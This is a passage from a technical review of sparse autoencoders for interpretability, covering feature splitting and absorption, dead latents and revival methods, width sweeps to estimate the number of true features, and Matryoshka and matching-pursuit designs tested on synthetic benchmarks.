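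The threshold terms probably explain this difference. A ReLU latent that fires only within 15 degrees of its atom on a circle of radius 1, with activation 1 at the centre of that arc, needs an encoder vector of length 29.3 and a threshold term of −28.3. At radius 1.1, its activation at the centre would be 3.9 instead of a proportional 1.1, and at radius 0.9 it wouldn't fire at all. Clean combination latents depend on fixed magnitudes for the same reason.

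Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. They leave open whether runaway tiling occurs in autoencoders for real networks. They estimate α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in autoencoders for the Gemma language model, but this estimate is doubtful. The firing rates fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which by their model's formula would make α negative and put these autoencoders in the harmless regime.

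When several latents tile a manifold, a researcher may still be able to recover it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes an autoencoder trained on synthetic doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips. No single latent covers a whole shape, but a researcher can reconstruct the shape from a group of latents.

### Latents as regions

Directions are poorly suited to describing a feature that is a curve, or one whose samples several latents share. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) instead defines a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs on which a ReLU latent fires lie on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs on which several latents all fire lie in the overlap of their regions.

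In these terms, splitting means that several smaller regions with almost no overlap together cover the region of one broad latent. Absorption means that the parent's latent fails to fire on part of a child's set, even though the parent's set contains all of the child's. Zhang, Lin and Lee attribute both to sparsity, since split latents that overlapped would fire together on many inputs.

Their theorems show that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from all other data exactly when the concept's convex hull (the smallest region containing it that has no dents or holes) doesn't touch the convex hull of the remaining data. Several latents firing together can separate it under the weaker condition that no other data lie inside or touch the concept's hull. A dictionary needs at least as many latents as concepts to give each distinct concept its own perfect latent, and that number is enough if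 every concept meets the one-latent condition.

The three-child family meets this condition. If the data also include samples without the family, four ReLU latents with the planted dictionary's encoder vectors detect the parent and each child perfectly. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why four latents absorb the parent. In the proofs, the encoder vectors can be chosen freely, so the results don't show which ones training finds.

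The theorems also show why a split parent is easy to miss. The three joint latents never fire together, so the overlap of their regions contains no data. To detect the parent, a researcher has to check whether any of the three fires, which corresponds to the union of their regions. Zhang, Lin and Lee's framework builds concepts from overlaps, and they note that it may represent such a union only approximately.

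The number of latents needed to approximate a concept with a smoothly curved boundary depends strongly on dimension. Zhang, Lin and Lee prove that m latents firing together can approximate a rounded convex region in r dimensions with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m^(2/(r − 1)). Halving this error bound takes twice as many latents in 3 dimensions and 32 times as many in 11.

One experiment used eight synthetic clusters of points to test the effect of requiring several latents to fire together. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent in a ReLU autoencoder with about nine active latents reached an F1 of 0.41, while requiring seven latents to fire together raised F1 to 0.89. In a TopK autoencoder, F1 rose from 0.44 with one latent to 0.96 with three. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what is achievable rather than what is typical.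 The results also show that a concept spread over several latents isn't always split, since here each latent supplied one side of the cluster's boundary and all of them were needed at once.

### An error or a finer description

Splitting is an error relative to the planted dictionary, and it can make reconstruction worse on new data. Suppose a fourth child, d₄, appears with the parent after training. The planted dictionary's parent latent still fires and reconstructs d₀, leaving an error of 1 for the unknown child. The three joint latents can use the encoder vectors √2 d₁, √2 d₂ and √2 d₃, which work perfectly on the training data, so the two dictionaries are equally accurate there. But none of the joint latents fires on d₀ + d₄, and the error is 2.

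Bricken and colleagues offered a more favourable reading, conjecturing that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in clusters of similar directions. A narrower dictionary would summarize each cluster with a less specific latent, so choosing the correct number of features would matter less than it seems. The three-child data fit this account if one takes the joint directions as the true features. Each pair of these directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the single averaged latent summarizes them. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly.

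The circle fits the conjecture less well, because its points form no finite set of ideal features. A wider dictionary can always divide the circle into shorter arcs, but beyond some width the extra arcs add almost nothing to the description. A hierarchy among the latents also does not prove that the data contain one. Zhang, Lin and Lee trained autoencoders on 12 overlapping clusters with no parent or child labels. The regions that the latents assigned to inner clusters still covered 92 to 95 per cent of the regions of their outer neighbours, while the outer regions covered only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner ones. Zhang, Lin and Lee attribute this apparent hierarchy to the geometry of the latents' boundaries.

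Evidence from outside the activations could help decide between the two readings. Bricken and colleagues found that their finer latents also differed in which next words they made more likely, which suggests that the language model used these distinctions. The synthetic activations described here don't feed into any later computation, so an experimenter can't run this test on them.

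## Dead latents and estimates of the true number of features

A surplus latent that doesn't duplicate, combine or split true features usually dies. Dead latents could therefore indicate that a dictionary is wider than the data require, and counting them could provide an estimate of N when it is unknown. But a latent can also be dead while true features are missing from the dictionary, because it never learned one, as in the two-feature example from Tang and colleagues.

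### How a latent dies

A latent's weights get a gradient only from samples on which it fires, so training doesn't change the weights of a latent that fires on no sample. When a latent's activation is zero, its decoder vector doesn't affect the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder vector or threshold term leaves the activation at zero. The latent can start firing again only if something else changes, such as the learned constant b or, in a TopK autoencoder, the activations of the latents it competes with.

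With an L1 penalty, a latent dies when firing raises the loss. Let r be the error on a sample when the latent is off, and let w be the latent's atom. A small activation f lowers the squared error by about 2f × (w · r) and raises the penalty by λf, so firing lowers the loss only if w · r is greater than λ/2.

Suppose that in a 64-dimensional space the reconstruction lacks only one feature, of magnitude 1. A random atom typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.125 with this feature. If λ is above 0.25, the penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, and training lowers the latent's activation until it dies, although the feature is still missing. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes this problem in practice, with the L1 penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction.

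The condition also explains what happens to surplus latents when every feature already has its own latent. If the features are perpendicular, the only remaining error is the shrinkage of λ/2 along each active feature. When one feature fires, a surplus latent at an angle θ to it has w · r = (λ/2) cos θ. This is below λ/2 unless the latent is an exact duplicate, so training pushes non-duplicates towards death. An exact duplicate has w · r = λ/2 and can stay alive. When two features fire together, a latent halfway between them has w · r = 0.71λ, which is above λ/2, so firing this combination latent reduces the loss.

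### How researchers revive dead latents

Methods for reviving dead latents use the reconstruction error to determine what those latents should learn. Bricken and colleagues periodically resampled latents that had not fired for many training steps, resetting their encoder weights to match samples that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

Jermyn and Templeton described a replacement, ghost grads, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The method counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for two million tokens. It runs a second forward pass with only the dead latents, using an exponential function instead of ReLU so that each one has a positive activation and a gradient. It then scales the output of this pass to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds a loss term for the mismatch between the two. This pushes the dead latents towards explaining the error and firing normally.

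Ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none, but took roughly twice as much compute. Without ghost grads, the share of dead latents grew with width and could exceed half in very large autoencoders, even with resampling. Conerly later reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug in the implementation had marked all latents as dead at the start of training, so the early results do not reliably show how well the method works.

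AuxK, an extra loss for TopK autoencoders, also trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. But it keeps the ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose value before the ReLU is negative.

### Revival when there is a real surplus

If the dictionary already contains every true feature, the effect of reviving dead latents should depend on the remaining reconstruction error. If a TopK autoencoder reconstructs every sample perfectly, a revived latent has nothing left to learn.

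An L1 autoencoder always leaves some error because of shrinkage. With perpendicular features and λ = 0.1, the squared error is 0.0025 when one feature fires and 0.0075 when three fire. Resampling towards the worst-represented samples would therefore favor samples with several active features and point the dead latents at the sums of those features. Latents in these directions are combination latents, which lower the L1 loss, so training would favor keeping them. Under superposition, a one-step encoder also leaves errors from interference, which revived latents could learn to correct.

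By this reasoning, revival would turn dead latents into live ones that match no single true feature. No experiment appears to have tested this on data where latents are known to outnumber true features. The study of activation outliers described next comes closest. It applied AuxK to planted features, but only with as many latents as features. A simple test would be to repeat the *Broken Latents* experiment, with its eight latents and four features, and add resampling. If the two dead latents came back as combinations or duplicates, the number of live latents would rise from six to eight while N stayed at four.

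### Death without a surplus

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that most latents can be dead even when the dictionary has no more latents than there are features. The TopK autoencoder had 100 latents for 100 planted features, and k was 5, the number of features active on each sample. The experimenters added the same vector, which had a single non-zero coordinate, to every sample and varied its size.

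What matters is how large the mean activation μ is compared with the variation around it. The paper measures this by R = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. (The paper calls this ratio γ, a letter that stands for the share of nested pairs in MAIS-O43.) Before training, b and the threshold terms are zero, so the value that latent j computes before the ReLU is

eⱼ · a = eⱼ · μ + eⱼ · (a − μ).

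A latent's pre-activation has one part that is the same for every sample and another that depends on which features are active. Suppose one input coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the encoder vector has a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate adds 10 on every sample, and the latent is always positive. If the weight is −0.01, the coordinate subtracts 10, and the latent never fires.

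This causes latents to die in two ways. Latents that point away from the mean have negative values on every sample, so ReLU sets them to zero. Others have positive values but never rank among the k largest, because the latents best aligned with the mean have larger values on every sample.

The paper derives a formula for each route. With 100,000 evaluation samples, the largest random fluctuation is about C = 4.26 standard deviations, so a latent is dead by ReLU if its constant part lies further than that below zero. For random encoder vectors, the probability is Φ(−C/R), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The probability of never reaching the top k, by either route, is about Φ(t − C/R), where t is the value that a share k/L of a normal distribution exceeds. For 100 latents and k = 5, t is 1.64, and the formulas give these shares at the start of training:

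| R | Never positive | Never among the five largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 34% | 89% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% |
| 50 | 47% | 94% |
| Limit for very large R | 50% | 95% |

In the synthetic experiments, the share of dead latents rose steadily with R, and the ReLU formula matched the measurements closely. The TopK formula is reliable only for R above about 3.

Most synthetic data don't have this problem. Without the added constant, R for these data would be only about 0.2 by a rough calculation, because random features mostly cancel in the mean. So such offsets probably explain few of the dead latents in the other synthetic experiments.

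### Slow recovery and its remedy

Training should eventually solve the problem, since the constant b can learn the mean and remove the offset. This took about 200,000 steps when R was 5 or less. After two million steps, b had covered only about 90 per cent of the distance to the mean at R = 20, and only 50 to 70 per cent at R of 30 or more, where 75 to 90 per cent of the latents were still dead.

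The constant b is slow to reach the mean μ because it moves in small steps. The live latents can reproduce the mean sooner, since the large inputs amplify any change in their encoder weights. Once they do, little of the mean remains in the reconstruction error, so the gradient on b is small.

At R = 20, latents that were dead only because they had lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, as the winning latents' activations fell. The same process pushed some live latents below zero, which made them dead by ReLU. At R of 30 or more, about as many latents died this way as revived, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed. When the experimenters froze b, the latents that were dead by ReLU never recovered, which confirms that their revival depends on b.

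AuxK prevented many of these new deaths but did not make b learn faster. The paper concludes that AuxK's benefit shrinks at high R. However, after about 800,000 steps in the test at R = 40, AuxK left almost as few dead latents as the best method.

Setting b to the centre of the data before training worked best. At R = 40, it kept the number of dead latents near zero throughout and cut the reconstruction error by a factor of ten. The mean max cosine similarity with the planted features was 0.97, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary autoencoder. With 100 random atoms in 50 dimensions, the mean would be about 0.35, so the ordinary autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the features.

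Even with centring, latents can die when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, or when a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty stops them activating during training.

### Sweeping the width to find N

The main attempt to estimate N from a sweep over widths is a 2022 Conjecture report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. They trained L1 autoencoders on data with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, using a grid of widths and L1 coefficients. Some planted features fired much more often than others, many were correlated, and their magnitudes varied.

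At the true width, recovery was good for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. Above the true width, the recovery score fell slowly, and wider dictionaries needed larger coefficients. Sharkey later wrote in a comment that he had divided the L1 term by the number of latents. Doubling the width therefore halved the penalty on each activation, which is at least part of why wider dictionaries needed larger coefficients.

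The report proposed three signs of the right width that don't require knowing the true features. The first was the appearance of dead latents. Almost none appeared at widths up to N, but they appeared when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. The widest dictionary without dead latents, at the largest penalty coefficient that still produced none, was within the range where recovery was best.

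The second sign was a flat region in the losses. Over a range of L1 coefficients, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant, then jumped when the penalty became too strong. The total of the activations had a similar plateau, and recovery was good where the two plateaus overlapped. Dictionaries that were too narrow had no such region, because any increase in sparsity made the reconstruction worse. According to the report, this sign was hard to use for choosing a width, and it was dropped in the 2023 update.

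The third was agreement between dictionaries. For each trained dictionary, Conjecture took the mean max cosine similarity between its atoms and those of every wider dictionary. The report argued that two dictionaries agree when both contain the true features, because there is only one correct set of features but many incorrect ones. A dictionary that is too narrow may contain mixtures that wider ones do not, and one that is too wide contains dead latents, whose atoms match nothing in particular. Agreement should therefore peak when the narrower dictionary has N latents.

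The average similarity should drop when the narrower dictionary has more than N latents. Suppose dictionaries with 1,024 and 2,048 latents both contain all 512 features, and their remaining latents are dead and have random atoms. In 256 dimensions, a random atom's best match among 2,048 others has a cosine similarity of about 0.21. Half the atoms in the narrower dictionary match perfectly and half score about 0.21, so the average is about 0.61. If the narrower dictionary had 512 latents, the average would be 1.

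However, agreement may not drop at widths below N. If a narrow dictionary keeps the most useful features without mixing them, all its atoms also appear in the wider dictionaries, and agreement is perfect at any width up to N. The sweep would then show a plateau ending at N instead of a peak. Conjecture reported that agreement peaked at the right settings, but a reader of its plot thought the highest value was at half the true width, which would fit a plateau better.

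### From planted features to a language model

The same signs were much less clear when Conjecture looked for them in a small language model with an internal width of 256. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and Conjecture took this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many readers had taken it too seriously, and he suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

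In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides from 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the synthetic data harder. They kept 512 features but placed them in 64 dimensions and made their frequencies follow a power law. They also used a smaller language model, with an internal width of 16. The plots for the synthetic data and the language model then looked much more alike, and the researchers very tentatively estimated that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features. But when they labelled 31 randomly chosen latents, they marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things, so the number of latents may not equal the number of features.

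Other researchers replicated the synthetic part of the original report in 2023 and published their code, so the result does not depend on one team's implementation. However, the replication used the same kind of data. Its plots also cap the number of dead latents at 100, so they show where latents begin to die but not whether the number of dead latents equals the surplus.

### An elbow in the error

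One could also estimate the number of features by finding the width at which adding latents stops improving the reconstruction. With 512 equally useful, perpendicular and independent features, an autoencoder with 256 latents would leave half the variance unexplained, one with 384 would leave a quarter, and one with 512 would leave almost none. A plot of unexplained variance against width would have a sharp bend, or elbow, at N = 512.

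Unequal frequencies make the bend much harder to see. If the features have the same magnitude and each one's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the unexplained share is about 10 per cent at 256 latents and 4 per cent at 384. Shrinkage and interference can easily add errors of this size, which would hide the point where the autoencoder learns the last true feature.

Anthropic's researchers found no elbow in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Reconstructing the activations well required either many active latents per sample or almost as many latents as samples in the dataset. Bricken and colleagues also tried choosing the dictionary that minimised the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this criterion did not reliably favour sparse or interpretable dictionaries.

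### When the count is wrong

Suppose a researcher estimates N by training a wide dictionary and counting the latents that fire. For four cases with known features, the estimates would be:

| Data and autoencoder | True features | Latents | Dead latents | Estimate of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent features, tied weights | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Four independent features, untied weights | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
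| One parent that always fires with one of three children | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Large constant offset (R of 30 or more), after two million steps | 100 | 100 | 75 to 90 | 10 to 25 |

The first two rows come from *Broken Latents*. The count is right for the tied autoencoder, but a duplicate latent and a combination latent raise it to six in the untied one. More training would not necessarily correct this count, because combination latents lower the L1 loss.

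The third row assumes that three latents learn the joint atoms and the fourth dies. The resulting estimate of three matches the number of directions the loss requires, but not the number of features the experimenter built into the data.

In the last row, the autoencoder failed to learn the features, and its dead latents look like a large surplus. Explained variance might not reveal the failure, because the live latents can reproduce the large constant offset. Measuring variance around the mean should reveal the poor reconstruction. Retraining with b set to the centre of the data would also reveal the failure, since the estimate would jump to nearly 100.

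The same problems affect agreement between dictionaries. A duplicate atom has a perfect match in any wider dictionary that contains the feature, so duplicates keep agreement high at widths above N. Combination latents can also keep it high if both dictionaries learn the same combinations. At widths below N, hedging lowers agreement, because a narrow dictionary's mixed atoms change once the missing features get their own latents.

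When a feature is a manifold such as a circle, surplus latents may never begin to die, however wide the autoencoder is. The sweep then measures how finely the dictionary can divide the circle, which depends on the penalty and the amount of data.

Conjecture's synthetic data avoided several of these difficulties. The planted features were single directions with no strict hierarchy, and their varied magnitudes made clean combination latents less useful. This may be why latents began to die at a width so close to the true number of features. The result gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on data with parent and child features or curved features.

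A researcher can also compare dictionaries of the same width that start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that agreement between such dictionaries fell as width grew. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them on the small language model Pythia-160M, while two with about 131,000 shared 30 per cent on the larger Llama 3 8B. The paper concluded that sparse autoencoders do not uncover one universal set of features. On planted data, falling agreement could also mean that the dictionaries are wider than N and fill up with arbitrary latents, so the decline does not give an estimate of N without a list of the true features.

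## Nested and sequential autoencoders

Widening a standard autoencoder reduces hedging but increases absorption, so changing the width alone trades one distortion of parent and child features for the other. Two newer designs are meant to avoid this trade-off. A Matryoshka autoencoder changes the loss so that the first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the data on their own. A matching-pursuit autoencoder changes the encoder so that it picks latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

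### Losses over nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training uses several prefixes of the dictionary, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on up to all L. Each prefix produces its own reconstruction, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The encoder computes each latent's activation once, so every prefix that contains the latent uses the same value.

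Suppose a parent d₁ and a child d₂ both have magnitude 1, and a dictionary of two latents has two prefixes, latent 1 alone and both latents together. In a standard autoencoder, absorption lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ whenever parent and child fire together, without adding error. In the nested version, latent 1 must also reconstruct these samples by itself. The error of this inner reconstruction is 1 if latent 1 fires, because only the child is missing, and 2 if absorption has switched latent 1 off. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and lowers the total penalty across both prefixes by about 1.59λ. It raises the loss unless λ is above about 0.63, which is much larger than the values in the toy experiments.

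This protection works only if some prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If both are in the shortest prefix, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption still lowers the loss. Latents added at the end of the dictionary can therefore learn new child features without encouraging absorption of parents in earlier prefixes.

The same reasoning suggests that nesting could prevent some of the problems of a dictionary that is too wide. Suppose there are four independent features, eight latents and an inner prefix of four. If a combination latent outside the prefix replaces the separate latents for two features whenever both fire, the inner reconstruction loses both features and has an error of 2. A duplicate outside the prefix also can't take over half of a feature's magnitude without leaving an inner error of 0.25. But an inner prefix of six would have room for two surplus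 latents, so full protection requires a boundary at the true number of features. Tang and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 16 times as many latents as features, but they reported how many features had a match, not what the surplus latents learned.

### A tree of 20 features

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. On average, about 1.23 features were active, all with the same magnitude. The standard and Matryoshka autoencoders both had 20 latents, one per feature, and trained on 8 million samples. For each batch, the Matryoshka version drew ten prefix lengths at random, with short ones more likely, and always included the full dictionary. With random lengths, the researcher doesn't have to guess where to put the boundaries.

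The results are maps of the cosine similarity between every atom and every true feature. A perfect dictionary's map would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the standard autoencoder, the children's atoms were also very similar to their parents' features, and the parents' latents stopped firing when a child was present. The Matryoshka autoencoder's map had a clear diagonal with only small values elsewhere, and its parent latents kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar difference in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where their measure of absorption was 0.05 for the Matryoshka design and 0.49 for BatchTopK, both with 40 active latents.

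The toy comparison shows that nesting can preserve parent features at matched width, but it includes no recovery score or training success rate.

### Every inner prefix is a narrow autoencoder

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues objected that an inner prefix has the same problem as any autoencoder with too few latents. A first prefix of 128 latents must reconstruct the data with only those latents, however wide the whole dictionary is. Hedging towards features that have no latent in the prefix then reduces its squared error.

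But they pointed out that hedging and absorption can cancel, because the two change the encoder of a parent's latent in opposite directions. They therefore multiplied each prefix's loss by an adjustable weight β, and called the result a balance Matryoshka autoencoder. With one inner prefix, β = 0 gives a standard autoencoder and β = 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka. A very large β trains the inner latents almost as if the others did not exist.

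Their test used the data from their absorption example, with one parent feature and three equally common child features. The autoencoder had four latents, with latent 1 alone as the inner prefix. At β = 0, absorption gave latent 1's encoder negative amounts of all three child features. When only the inner loss trained latent 1, these amounts were positive. At β = 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the dictionary was almost perfect.

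Every run started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that training at β = 0.25 stays close to the planted features, but not that it would find them from random weights.

A rough calculation for one parent and one child, which is not in the paper, shows how the balance works. Let ρ be the number of samples with both features divided by the number with the parent alone, and leave out the constant b. When both distortions are small, latent 1's decoder contains about

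ρβ / (1 + β)

units of the child for every unit of the parent, while its encoder contains about

ρβ / (1 + β) − λ / 2β.

The first term comes from hedging and the second from absorption. If the child fires on 20 per cent of the parent's samples, ρ is 0.25. The table uses λ = 0.025, so the two terms balance at β = 0.25. The table's first and last rows come from the full loss, because the approximation fails at β = 0 and is less accurate for very large β.

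| Inner weight β | Child in the decoder of latent 1 | Child in the encoder of latent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Very large | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In this case, an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder has about half as much hedging as a single-latent autoencoder. The outer loss limits hedging because a mixed parent atom causes an error whenever the parent fires alone, and the child's latent can't subtract the excess. Balancing corrects the encoder completely but leaves a little of the child in the decoder.

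The formula also shows that the right weight, β, depends on how often the child fires. The more often it fires, the more hedging it causes and the smaller β needs to be. With λ still at 0.025, children that fire on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's samples would need weights of about 1.15, 0.25 and 0.12 if each were the only child.

Chanin and colleagues found this limitation in a second experiment, where the three children had these probabilities. The best single weight, about 0.17, left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest, as the formula predicts. They still considered this much better than full hedging or full absorption, and suggested learning a separate weight for each latent. In Gemma-2-2b, giving each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger prefix improved several measures over both the standard autoencoder and the ordinary Matryoshka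 design, but no setting was best on every measure.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It doesn't have separate encoder vectors. The algorithm starts with the whole activation as the unexplained remainder, then repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the remainder.
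2. Add this dot product to the activation of the atom's latent.
3. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the same number, from the remainder.

Each step makes the remainder perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and the reconstruction error never rises. Because later choices depend on earlier ones, the encoder can compute functions that one linear map followed by a ReLU can't.

Duplicate latents also can't share a feature's magnitude the way they can under an L1 penalty. If two latents have the atom d₂ and one fires, it removes everything along d₂ from the remainder, so the other's dot product with the remainder is zero. Two nearly equal atoms could still divide a feature's samples between them.

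The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never revises earlier steps, so it can select the wrong features even with a perfect dictionary. The introductory example had the features d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose feature 1 fires with magnitude 2 and feature 4 with magnitude 1, so the activation is (2.6, 0.8, 0). Its dot products with the four atoms are 2.6, 0.8, 0 and 2.2, so matching pursuit selects d₁ and subtracts 2.6 d₁. The remainder is (0, 0.8, 0), which matches d₂ better than d₄. After the second step the reconstruction is perfect, but the encoder has selected features 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 4.

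### Matching pursuit on the feature tree

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with L1, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on the same 20-feature tree. In their version, magnitudes varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, an average of 1.36 features were active, and siblings never fired together. They also varied the cosine similarity between siblings' directions from 0 to 0.9. The paper calls this similarity "correlation", though it doesn't measure how often features fire together.

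When the features were perpendicular, matching pursuit recovered the whole dictionary and the exact activations. In the L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders, the child atoms contained part of the parent feature, and the parent latents still fired when a child was present, but too weakly. This partial absorption would be expected when magnitudes vary.

Two of the four Matryoshka autoencoder runs that the paper shows failed, and the successful ones had negative cosine similarities between siblings' atoms. Hedging could explain these negative values. If the parent's atom contains 0.1 units of each of its three children, it adds a little of all three whenever the parent fires. When one child is present, that child's latent has to subtract its two siblings. The siblings' atoms would then have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, although the true features are perpendicular. The failed runs may reflect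 shorter training, since these autoencoders were trained on 3 million samples and those of Bussmann and colleagues on 8 million.

Matching pursuit still recovered the features perfectly when the similarity between siblings was 0.3. It recovered them partially at 0.6 and failed at 0.9, where all the designs did badly.

Choosing latents in sequence may not explain the matching-pursuit autoencoder's success, because it differed from the other designs in two more ways. It had tied weights, and a tied one-step autoencoder had already avoided absorption in the earlier toy experiments. It also had no sparsity target. Its encoder kept adding latents until the remainder was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing.

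Without a limit on active latents, absorption has no benefit here and can add error. Suppose the parent fires with magnitude 1.7 and the child with 1.3. The planted atoms reconstruct this exactly in two steps. If the dictionary instead contains d₁ and the joint atom (d₁ + d₂)/√2, matching pursuit picks the joint atom first, then adds 0.2 of the parent. This leaves 0.2 too much of the child, a squared error of 0.04 that no further step can remove. But if only one latent could fire, the joint atom would have by far the lower error, so absorption would again help. Training a tied one-step autoencoder on the same tree would show whether the sequential encoder is needed.

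Costa and colleagues warn that matching pursuit may work poorly on data without a hierarchy and that greedy selection can be fragile when there is a lot of noise. They don't present matching pursuit as a better design in general.

### Four features for every latent

*SynthSAEBench* tests both designs on a much harder problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents for the benchmark's 16,384 features. They varied the average number of active latents (L0) from 15 to 45 and ran each setting from five random starts, using 200 million samples per run.

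The benchmark's hierarchy particularly favors absorption. The generator keeps siblings from firing together and scales a child's magnitude in proportion to its parent's, so a single atom combining parent and child fits most samples quite well.

The additional correlations between features are weak. A rough calculation from the generator's settings puts the typical correlation between the random numbers that decide whether two features fire at about 0.05, positive or negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the setting that controls this strength from 0 to 0.25, but the generator scales the correlations down when they become too large to be valid. By the same calculation, this caps the typical value at about 0.08. The cap may be why raising the setting changed the scores so little, and the experiment provides little evidence about features that are strongly correlated but not in a hierarchy.

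The Matryoshka design had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came next, with similar scores. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but had poor feature scores. The ranking was similar with a deeper hierarchy, in which each parent had two children and each root had up to six generations below it. The L1 design did poorly on every measure in this deeper hierarchy.

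The Matryoshka design succeeded on these data, so hedging in the inner prefixes did not outweigh the design's benefits. But the data suited the design, because about two thirds of the features belonged to family trees and the shortest prefix had 128 latents, the same as the number of root features, which were also the most frequent. A researcher working on a language model wouldn't know where to put such a boundary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the features fired independently, the Matryoshka design recovered no more of them than BatchTopK did.

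It also lost its lead in MCC to the L1 autoencoder when magnitudes varied widely. Increasing their standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 raised MCC and lowered F1 for every design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that large firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while small ones become harder to distinguish from the overlap with other features. They don't know why the L1 design benefits most.

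### The gap to supervised probes

The best F1 score of any autoencoder was about 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on labels that mark when each feature fires. For the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97.

The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, because the autoencoder's score uses whichever feature is closest to each latent. The probes also use labels, and each has a threshold tuned for its own feature. But a probe is only a linear map with a threshold, so an encoder of about the same form could detect the common features almost perfectly. The limits of one-step encoding therefore can't explain most of the gap in F1, although recovering a feature's exact magnitude is harder than detecting it.

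No single sparsity setting closed the gap. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

The Matryoshka design also had many more dead latents at an L0 of 15, when few latents could fire, than at higher settings, and BatchTopK had some too. Most of these latents still fired very occasionally, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret as a sign that training had settled in a poor solution. They attribute the Matryoshka design's lower scores at low L0 to this training problem rather than to the nesting.

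Part of the cause was the AuxK loss, which normally trains dead latents on the error of the whole dictionary. But a dead latent in the first prefix needs to reduce the error of those 128 latents, which is much larger and has different causes. Computing a separate AuxK loss for each prefix improved the scores and reduced the number of dead latents, but did not eliminate them. Matching-pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents in any setting, and L1 autoencoders had none if the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

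### Better reconstruction with worse features

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructed so well with such poor features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with 25 active latents. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other design. They conclude that the sequential encoder uses chance overlaps to reduce reconstruction error without learning the planted features.

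A rough estimate for a dictionary of 4,096 random atoms shows how large this effect could be. At each step, matching pursuit picks the atom closest to the remainder, and this atom is closer on average in fewer dimensions.

| Dimensions | Share of squared length that one step removes | Share explained after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 768 | 1.7% | 35% |
| 256 | 5% | about 70% |

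These atoms are unrelated to the true features, yet 25 of them explain most of the data in 256 dimensions. A trained dictionary can explain more by adapting its atoms to the data, and reducing reconstruction error does not require those atoms to match the true features.

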